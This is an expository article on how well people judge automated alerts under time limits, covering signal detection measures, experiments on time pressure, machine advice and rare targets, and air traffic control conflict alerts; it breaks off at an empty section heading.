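# How well people judge automated alerts when they have minutes to decide

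## What a time-limited review is and how to judge it

An escalation review is a person's decision on a case that an automated system has passed to them. Air traffic controllers make such decisions when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, nurses when a bedside monitor sounds, and programmers when an AI coding agent proposes a command that could delete files. The monitor, which is the automated system that watches and raises the alerts, can examine far more events than any person could, but a person must decide the cases it cannot safely settle alone. Often that person has seconds or minutes. The time window is the time between an alert and the moment after which a decision no longer helps. Its length usually depends on the danger and not on the reviewer. When two aircraft are converging, for example, it depends on their speeds.

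Lawmakers now rely on such reviews. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a strict standard in which oversight works only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person at the screen is not enough. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

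### From event to decision

An automated alert starts with a score. A face recognition system at a border, for instance, computes a number for how similar the faces in two photographs are. The system then compares the score with a threshold to produce a yes or a no. In a system that monitors for danger, a score above the threshold raises an alert and no one reviews anything below it, so whoever sets the threshold decides which cases a person will see.

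Next, a person sees a summary, which may be a line of text or a flashing symbol. It rarely contains the whole case, so the reviewer has to look up the rest in the time available or decide without it. *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding, and its alarm timeline includes an allowable response time. All the steps have to fit into that time, so an operator who notices an alarm ten seconds late has that much less time to diagnose the problem and respond.

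If nobody decides in time, a default applies, and in a busy queue it may settle more cases than the reviewer does. *Set Human Oversight*, by the software company HiveMQ, describes an industrial AI agent that submits an action for review and applies a preset timeout action if the waiting period runs out. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, told participants who were searching X-ray images for guns and knives that a missing answer would count as "no threat".

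Some alerts should not be in the queue at all. A Siemens white paper on alarm management (2021) cites an industry standard's rule that an alarm must require a response from the operator. It therefore helps to distinguish false alerts, which report a danger that is absent, from nuisance alerts, which need no action from the person whether or not they are accurate. For example, a warning about two aircraft that the controller has already turned away from each other may be accurate and still be a nuisance.

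### Approval first, or a chance to stop

An alert can hold an action until someone approves it, or let the action run until someone intervenes. The difference is easy to miss because both may appear on a screen as a message with two buttons. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the common terms "human-in-the-loop" for a system that can complete nothing without a person's confirmation and "human-on-the-loop" for one that normally runs by itself under supervision.

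A mixed form of review gives the person a limited time to veto an action before the computer takes it. This is the sixth of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. On the fifth level, the computer acts if the person approves, and on the seventh, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. The sixth level can look like an approval step, but the computer acts even if the person doesn't respond.

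A slow reviewer holds up harmless work if actions wait for approval, and lets harmful actions go ahead if they run without waiting. Designers who find neither outcome acceptable can add a hard block, an automatic stop that the reviewer cannot override. Some tasks allow no review because the device has to act too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shneiderman gives airbags and pacemakers as examples.

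### A queue of 443 alerts

The catch rate is the share of truly harmful cases that the reviewer stops, and the wrongful block rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer stops. Judging a review requires both, since a reviewer who blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. It also requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, and the decision delay, which is the time from the alert to the decision. If an action is already running, a correct block counts as a miss when it comes after the time window has closed.

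A monitor that catches most harmful actions can still produce mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that an automated process takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, a base rate of 0.5%. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 4% of the rest, it produces 45 true alerts and 398 false ones, so only about 10% of the 443 alerts the reviewer faces are real. Monitors in actual use can have a similar proportion of real alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a study of a widely deployed sepsis warning in which 12% of alerts were real.

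Reviewing the queue at two minutes per item takes one person 886 minutes, which is nearly 15 hours, or about two working days with no breaks. Five harmful actions never enter the queue, so the whole chain catches at most 90% of harmful actions, even with a flawless reviewer.

A reviewer who approves everything is right 398 times out of 443, about 90% of the time, but misses all 45 of the cases they are supposed to find. Their accuracy is high only because those cases are rare.

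### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory offers a better measure. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful cases give more on average, but the amounts vary, so harmful and harmless cases form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer blocks every case above some point on the scale, called the decision threshold or criterion. The results depend on this threshold and, separately, on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how far apart the curves are. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the method works for a person, a machine or both together, so all three can be put on the same scale.

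The usual measure of sensitivity is

d' = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful block rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful from harmless cases at all. The threshold has its own measure,

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful block rate)]

which is zero for a reviewer with no leaning, negative for one who tends to block and positive for one who tends to approve.

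Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs of face photographs each. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar, and the other three showed the same person twice. Answering "different people" amounts to blocking the algorithm's match. The volunteers wrongly blocked 33% of the true matches. They caught 91.5% of the false matches that the algorithm would accept only at a fairly lenient setting. Since z(91.5%) is 1.37 and z(33%) is −0.44, d' (the difference between them) is 1.81. For false matches that the algorithm would accept at a much stricter setting, the catch rate fell to 79% and d' to 1.24.

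The volunteers had no time limit, and the ratio of nine to three may have encouraged them to answer "different", as Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the drop in d' suggests that a better algorithm does not make the reviewer's job easier. A stricter algorithm makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder for people to see.

Where should the reviewer draw the line? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard answer. Put in terms of a review, the person should block when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a harmful case than from a harmless one, with

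β = (harmless cases ÷ harmful cases) × (cost of a wrongful block ÷ cost of a miss).

The loss from each error here includes the value of the correct decision it replaces. The example queue has nearly nine harmless alerts for every harmful one. If both errors cause equal losses, the reviewer should block only when the evidence is at least about nine times as likely to appear with a harmful alert as with a harmless one. If missing a harmful alert causes a hundred times the loss of blocking a harmless one, even weak evidence is enough to block. On this view, over-reliance on a machine means using an evidence threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict.

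The practical effect is large. Take reviewers with a d' of 1.8, close to what the face volunteers achieved on the easier pairs, and give them the 443 alerts:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a wrongful block | Catch rate | Wrongful block rate | Alerts approved | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 38% | 2% | 95% | 92% |
| 10 times as high | 83% | 20% | 73% | 80% |
| 100 times as high | 99% | 67% | 30% | 39% |
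| (Reviewer approves everything) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The first three reviewers are equally able, and each uses the best threshold for the stated consequences of errors. The reviewer who is right only 39% of the time is the best choice when a miss would be catastrophic.

The monitor also has a sensitivity and a threshold. If it flags 90% of harmful actions and 4% of harmless ones, its d' is about 3.0. If its designers raise the threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless actions, and d' stays the same, it flags 76% of harmful ones. The queue then shrinks from 443 alerts to about 138, of which 38 are real, and the monitor misses 12 harmful actions instead of five. In a little over four and a half hours, a reviewer could spend two minutes on each alert in the shorter queue or 37 seconds on each in the longer one. The longer queue stops more harm only if the reviewer's catch rate at 37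 seconds per alert is more than 84% of the catch rate at two minutes.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, mathematically analysed systems that pair an automated detector with a person. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the detector alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the detector and person together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the person's workload into account.

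The theory simplifies by sorting actions into harmful and harmless, when a real action can be somewhat harmful. It also has trouble with timing. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined cases in which air traffic controllers acted independently of an alert, or waited for more information before responding to one. Someone who scores only whether an action followed the alert can mistake either case for a failure.

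### What less time does

A time limit creates time pressure only when it is short relative to the time the task requires, a distinction that *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) draws from earlier research on decisions. A reviewer who has ten minutes for a two-minute check is under no pressure, while one who has two minutes but needs four just to open the right records is under severe pressure.

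When time really is short, the reviewer may gather less evidence. Harmful and harmless cases then look more alike, the two curves overlap more, and sensitivity falls. For example, a luggage screener can stop searching after finding a knife but has to look everywhere to rule one out, and a short limit cuts into that full search. Rieger and colleagues found that participants under the tighter limit uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no threat. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites further reasons from psychology: stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, and hurried people stay closer to the first information they see. In an escalation review, that is often the monitor's summary.

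Less time can also shift the threshold while sensitivity stays the same. Blocking may require writing an explanation or calling a colleague, while approving may take one click, so a reviewer who is falling behind has a reason to demand stronger evidence before blocking. The threshold can also shift the other way if the reviewer fears blame for a miss and blocks whatever they had no time to read.

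Suppose an unhurried reviewer catches 80% of real problems and wrongly blocks 20% of harmless cases, a d' of about 1.7. Under pressure, those figures might become 69% and 31%, which lowers d' to about 1.0 but leaves the threshold unchanged. They might instead become 62% and 8%, which leaves d' at about 1.7 but means the reviewer is more reluctant to block. Someone who tracks only the catch rate would see a decline in both cases and think the second was worse. More time or a clearer display might help in the first case, while in the second it would make more sense to change the consequences the reviewer faces for blocking. Often d' and the threshold will both change, as when a person reads one line and approves anything that is not obviously wrong.

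Researchers now apply the same distinction to machine reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, sets out two predictions about what happens when the overseer reads a long, rigorous-looking record of another system's work. The record might be convincing enough to make errors harder to catch, which would lower d'. Or each additional step might give the overseer more to doubt, which would shift its threshold towards rejection and lead it to reject some correct work.

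### Why one needs known answers

Organisations usually have figures on how often reviewers approve, how often they override a warning (proceed despite it) and how often they agree with the machine. None of these measures quality by itself. In the example queue, a perfect reviewer overrides 90% of the alerts, because 90% are false. Someone who approves nine in ten of the flagged actions at random has the same override rate but catches only about four or five of the 45 harmful ones. So the fact that doctors often override drug warnings does not show on its own whether the doctors are careless or the warnings are poor. Sánchez suggests override rates as a possible safety indicator for medical AI, but says researchers still have to validate them.

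Agreement between reviewers has the same weakness, since two people who approve everything agree perfectly. Dwell time, which is how long a warning stays on screen before the person closes it, is a little more informative. Someone who closes a long warning after half a second did not read it, but a long dwell time may mean either that the person read carefully or that they stepped away.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which cases were harmful. One method is to plant errors, as researchers have done by inserting harmful commands among the approval prompts of AI coding agents. The planted errors have to be about as difficult to judge as real ones. They should also be about as rare, because people who expect many errors look harder and block more readily. But with few planted errors, the measurement is imprecise. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly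 be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the hits and one to the total, which turns five out of five into 92%.

In the other method, experts re-examine a sample of real decisions later, with more time and the full record. The sample has to include approved cases, or it will contain no misses. It should also include some events that the monitor never flagged, because the reviewer's figures don't cover those. An expert who knows the outcome may find the danger more obvious than it was at the time. Hiding the outcome and showing the expert the original summary before the rest of the file can reduce this hindsight bias.

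### How reviews fail

Some of the ways reviews go wrong have had names for decades, mostly from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after a person has seen many that needed no action. Psychologists were studying it as the "cry wolf" effect by the 1980s, and laboratory work in the 1990s found that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have proved true. In the example queue, that would mean acting on one alert in ten. This is partly reasonable, because the person has learned how often the monitor is right, but it also makes them miss real alerts. Siemens lists nuisance alarms among the reasons plant operators ignore alarms.

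Automation bias is close to the opposite problem, a tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. According to Sánchez, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine. It matters most in an escalation review when the machine adds a recommendation or a reason to the alert. A reviewer can have both problems on the same shift, ignoring a noisy monitor and then trusting the fluent explanation attached to the case.

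Rubber-stamping means approving without examining the case. Human factors researchers discuss much the same behaviour under the name "complacency". Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a reviewer with such a target may rubber-stamp even if they think poorly of the system.

Context loss means that a reviewer lacks information that was available earlier or to someone else. Human factors researchers encountered it when automation changed the jobs of pilots and plant operators from doing the work to monitoring it. *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and warns that less involvement may make them understand the system less well and respond more slowly in an emergency. Reviewers can also lack information because it is in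 another system or arrives late.

These problems call for different remedies, and the catch rate alone is not enough to tell which one is present. If a reviewer does better with more time and the same information, they were deciding too fast. If the missing facts help but extra minutes do not, they lacked context. A reviewer who has enough time and context but still approves nearly everything is probably acting out of habit, whether that habit began with false alerts, trust in the machine or a quota. Researchers can make these comparisons in an experiment by changing one condition at a time. Accident reports seldom allow them, because several things went wrong together and the events cannot be rerun.

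## Experiments on time limits, rare errors and machine advice

People who answer faster make more errors in almost every task psychologists have tried. The standard account of this speed-accuracy tradeoff is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978 as a theory of memory. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and changes a little with every moment of looking. On average, the total moves towards the correct answer at a speed called the drift rate (v), which is high for clear cases and low for ambiguous ones. Random noise (s) also pushes the total up and down. The person answers "harmful" when the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, and "harmless" when it reaches a lower one, −a. An error happens when noise carries the total to the wrong boundary first.

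Two formulas follow from this:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2va/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A person in a hurry lowers the boundary, which means settling for less evidence. If the drift and the noise both equal 1 and time runs in minutes, the model gives these results:

| Boundary | Error rate with no deadline | Average time | Cases still undecided after one minute |
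|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 116 seconds | 76% |
| 1 | 12% | 46 seconds | 25% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 14 seconds | under 1% |

Each second saved adds more error as the boundary is lowered. Going from the highest boundary to the middle one saves 70 seconds and adds 10 percentage points of error, while the next step down saves only 32 seconds and adds 15 points.

The last column shows the effect of a one-minute deadline. A reviewer who keeps the highest boundary makes very few errors but has no answer after one minute in three-quarters of cases, or in 87% of harder cases with half the drift. A default then settles the case, or the reviewer picks the answer with more evidence so far. Picking the leading answer is much better than guessing. A reviewer who does so after using the full minute on every case is right 84% of the time. The best strategy is to lower the boundary as the deadline approaches,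 accepting weaker evidence in the last seconds than in the first.

For a reviewer who always uses all the available time (T), sensitivity is d' = 2v√T/s. Sensitivity grows with the square root of time, so doubling d' takes four times as long. When the reviewer can't see the deciding fact because context has been lost, the drift (v) is zero and the error rate is 50% wherever the decision boundary is set.

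Psychologists have mostly fitted the model to choices that take a second or two. A review that lasts minutes also includes opening and reading records, so the model predicts the direction of an effect better than its size.

### How much a time limit costs without advice

In *The PERFORM Study*, Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology 60 multiple-choice clinical cases, 40 without a time limit and 20 with one. No machine advised them. Their accuracy was 73.2% on the untimed cases and 49.6% on the timed ones.

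Much of that drop may have occurred because the timed cases were different and harder. After adjusting for difficulty, Martinelli and colleagues put timed accuracy at 56.5%, a fall of about 17 points. They also gave all 60 cases to eight language models, whose accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. If that drop of 9 points reflects harder questions, the time limit itself lowered the doctors' accuracy by about 14 points. This figure is still rough, because the doctors all came from one training programme in Messina and the published accuracy rates are hard to reconcile. The rates for the five years of training average about 55% across the group, but the overall rate is given as 65%.

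### Advice under a countdown

In the drift-diffusion model, a machine's advice can act as a head start that moves the starting total towards the machine's answer. With a head start of 0.5 and the same drift and noise as in the table, wrong advice raises the error rate from 2% to 5% when the boundary is at 2, and from 12% to 36% when it is at 1. Correct advice lowers the error rate from 12% to 3% when the boundary is at 1. At either boundary, this head start reduces errors overall only if the machine is right more than 73% of the time. The model therefore predicts that hurried people will rely more on advice, and that this will help or hurt them depending on how often the machine is right.

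Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Under time pressure, participants depended on the aid more, and their performance improved if the aid was highly reliable but suffered if it was not. Rice and Keller also reported greater compliance under time pressure in separate work that year. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* followed up that work with an aid that was 95% reliable. People with plenty of time tended to overrule such an aid and do worse than it would have done alone, so a time limit helped them.

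Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested a much weaker machine in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a page of rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw a 60-second timer on each puzzle, which turned red at zero but let them carry on. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it:

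| When the advice appeared | Accuracy, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| A random mix of these | 73%, 73% | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

(The accuracy scores give half credit for an inferior medicine.)

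Under the timer, average accuracy fell 15 points among participants without advice but only three among those who saw it with the puzzle. However, those who saw the advice also followed far more of the machine's bad recommendations. That trade-off suits someone who has to get through many puzzles but not someone who has to catch the machine's mistakes, and the problem would hardly show in the accuracy score. The figures for bad advice need some care because they count every match between person and machine, including those where the person would have chosen the same medicine unaided.

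In the first experiment, 159 participants followed 51% of the bad advice without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant rise. Everyone alternated between timed and untimed five-minute shifts, and those who had worked under the timer kept much the same pace after it was gone. If that happens at work too, people may not return to careful review as soon as they have a quiet hour.

The best experiment with professionals, who are harder to recruit, is small. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI whose detections were highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

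The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With a countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI. The experts also moved further towards the AI's number when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

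Rosbach and colleagues also examined whether the countdown led experts to make more serious mistakes. One common DNA test needs a tumour share of at least 25%, so they counted the cases in which an expert's estimate had been on the correct side of 25% and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and half of those were under the countdown. Correct advice led experts to fix a wrong estimate 29 times. In the 38 cases, errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were only 19 cases in each group.

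The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. But some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since two estimates of the same image made a fortnight apart will differ anyway, and nobody repeated the task without the AI.

### Where the experiments disagree

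By contrast, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were less likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had less time for their final decision. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated counts. They gave a first answer alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each answer separately. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

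Two luggage-screening experiments varied both the time limit and when the machine's advice came. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely less on machine advice under time pressure. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image. When the advice came before participants inspected the image, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people without an aid. Person and machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone. Rieger and colleagues' luggage study also found that people under time pressure were more likely to miss dangerous items, even with automated support.

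Most of these results could be explained by hurried people keeping whatever answer they already have. If the machine's answer is on the screen from the start, they keep it. If they have already committed to their own answer, a short limit leaves them little time to change it. Swaroop and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the timer raised agreement with bad advice by 18 points when the advice came first and by 8 when it came second. The explanation is still a guess, though, because no single experiment has varied the order, the time limit and the machine's accuracy together.

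In the timed half of the second alien experiment, asking people for their own answer before showing the advice took 14 seconds more per puzzle than showing the advice immediately. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who followed a lot of bad advice and those who followed little, a habit that stayed fairly stable over the 20 minutes. In the condition that mixed the types of advice, those who followed a lot of bad advice got 55% of hard puzzles right when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about as well either way. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the data, but it suggests that advice could be delayed only for the reviewers and cases that need it.

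### Wrong advice without a deadline

Wrong advice harms people's judgment even when they have time to think. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone, but the 36-point gap among the most experienced is hard to explain without the advice.

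Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to notice or to believe. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, and the group with unaltered advice scored 85%. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 points. Sánchez reviewed a trial of doctors trained in AI literacy and the mammography experiment, and treats such findings as signals that need confirmation because they come from single studies or from designs with gaps.

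Doctors also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. People therefore don't always defer to machines, and the doctors with access to GPT-4 would have done better in this trial if they had deferred more.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, of which 13 reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Wrong advice often lowered clinicians' performance, although they agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people resisted it better. Explanations, a popular remedy, gave mixed results, and in three studies they worsened clinicians' performance when the advice was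 wrong. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves.

Advice from a machine that is often wrong can still help a little. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students, with feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an injury or disease. Each participant judged only three examinations, so the study gives little evidence of how people respond once they have learned how often such a machine fails.

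Advice can also mislead by pointing at the wrong place. In one experiment, airport screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector had marked something elsewhere in the image.

### When the thing to find is rare

Errors were common in these experiments. The suggestions were wrong for about a quarter of the mammograms, and the pathologists' AI had trouble with half of its images. Reviewers at work usually face much rarer problems, and rarity itself causes misses.

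In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. Someone who has found nothing in fifty images learns that "nothing there" is nearly always right, and gives that answer faster. People also want stronger evidence before they answer "yes". Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) that rarity moved people's decision threshold but left their sensitivity about the same. Raising the threshold somewhat is sensible, since the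 best threshold depends on the base rate, but people raise it even when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect outside the laboratory by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service over several months, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory readers knew that they were in an experiment, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the screening radiologists were specialists doing their ordinary work, and the effect was about as large as it had been for students with pictures of tools.

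### Attempts to correct it

One explanation was that people in these experiments see the target but have fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. An undo button would then be a simple remedy for approving out of habit. Wolfe's group used simulated baggage, with more cluttered images and more varied targets. People corrected some of their misses, but rare targets remained harder to find. The two results are compatible if rhythm causes most misses in easy searches and early stopping causes most of them in difficult ones, because people who stop before they see the target don't know they have a mistake to correct.

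Making people slow down did not remove the effect either. A short burst of practice did work in the 2007 experiments. During the practice, targets were common and people learned after every image whether they had been right. They then kept a better threshold through a longer stretch with rare targets and no feedback.

Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns from a message whether they caught or missed the fake threat. With this method, screeners see threats more often and get feedback that they almost never get from real bags. Airports can also measure how often screeners catch the fake threats.

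It is much less clear whether the fake images make screeners better at finding real threats. Real bombs are so rare that no airport can compare how many its screeners catch with and without the images. The laboratory evidence supports concentrated practice with many targets, and a few fake images spread over a shift provide less practice than that. Screeners can also learn to recognise the stock of images, or the slightly unnatural way the software blends them into a bag, which raises their scores without improving their ability to find an unfamiliar weapon. Covert tests, in which an inspector carries a real object through the checkpoint, avoid this problem but produce far fewer cases.

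Planted cases also take up time. In the example queue of 443 alerts, 45 are real, or about one in ten. Raising that share to a half would take 353 planted cases and, at two minutes each, nearly 12 more hours. If reviewers then missed real alerts at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools, they would miss about three of the 45 instead of about seven. Raising the share to one in five would take 55 planted cases and just under two hours. A practice session of 20 cases at the start of a shift, half of them harmful and each followed by the right answer, would take 40 minutes, and the 2007 experiments found a benefit from this kind of practice.

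## Conflict alerts in routine air traffic control

Air traffic control systems store radar tracks, alerts and, for 45 days, radio calls. Researchers can use these recordings to study how controllers respond to alerts in ordinary work, whereas volunteers in an experiment know they are being tested. Two groups have done this with recordings from the United States. Controllers did not respond to many of the alerts, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether the alerts need fixing.

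### How the software predicts a conflict

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. In en route airspace, where aircraft fly between airports, the usual limit is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe the version that American en route centres were using at the time. It took each aircraft's current speed and heading and looked for conflicts in the next two to three minutes. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, the predicted distance between them after time t is

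d(t) = |r + vt|

The alert goes off if this distance falls below the limit within the look-ahead time and the aircraft will also be too close in height.

Suppose two jets at the same height are approaching a crossing point at right angles, each flying eight nautical miles a minute. One is 16 miles from the crossing and the other is 20. They are almost 26 miles apart now, but on these tracks they will come within five miles of each other in 113 seconds and pass 2.8 miles apart. Software that predicts positions two minutes ahead therefore raises an alert now. The labels beside the two aircraft start flashing on the radar screen, and in some control rooms an alarm also sounds. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook, the controller must then "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay" and take appropriate action.

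If one of the jets is due to start descending in 20 seconds, the alert may be false. The controller knows about the descent, but the software may not account for it, because controllers give most instructions by radio and don't always type them in. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid some of these false alerts by letting the descent begin first, but it would also leave less time to act when the danger is real.

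The low-altitude warning works similarly. It compares an aircraft's projected height with a minimum for the area below, which the software looks up in a stored grid. A badly set grid can produce false warnings every day. In one recording, a pilot asked why a published approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller blamed the grid and did not know "if or when they'll ever fix it".

### True and false alerts at five centres

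In 2006, FAA managers asked for a study of these alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. In both cases the controllers seemed to have missed the alert or failed to respond properly. US accident investigators had reached similar conclusions about 11 accidents they investigated between 2002 and 2006. Frequent false alerts may have made controllers less responsive to real ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. A conflict alert also preceded the collision near Washington in January 2025.

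*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for this effect in the radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts from en route centres. An alert is true if the aircraft would have come too close without any action. The tracks show this fairly directly when both aircraft kept to their course, but when one turned or climbed, an analyst has to judge where its old track would have led. The researchers counted any change of path as a response and recorded how long after the alert it came.

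The researchers classed 45% of the alerts as false, with rates at individual centres from 28% to 58%. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts from five facilities, with 47% classed as false. Dropping two alerts cannot lower the rate by two points, so the researchers probably also reclassified a few between versions. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions, but it suggests that some alerts were hard to classify.

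Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make controllers less responsive to true ones. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond later, and aircraft there did not lose separation more often. Those centres did have more non-responses overall, but that would happen even with perfect controllers, who would leave all the false alerts unanswered. These made up 28% of alerts at one centre and 58% at another.

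Five centres is a small sample for this comparison. If it uses one average per centre, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Performance was about the same at centres with higher and lower rates of false alerts, but even the lowest rate was more than one in four, so the study cannot show how controllers would behave if false alerts were rare.

According to the researchers, controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off because they had already seen the conflict coming. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Rice and Corvin, 2020), a literature review, attributes the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. Rice also worked on the alert study. A controller has usually been directing both aircraft for some time before an alert, whereas a nurse or a content moderator may first learn of a case from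 the alert.

When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, however, controllers relied on the alerts more but complied with them less. That is, in the cases where they most needed help, they were more likely to wait for an alert before acting and less likely to act once it came. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the software in general, but suggested that designers might adapt it to these conflicts.

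### Alerts that nobody answered

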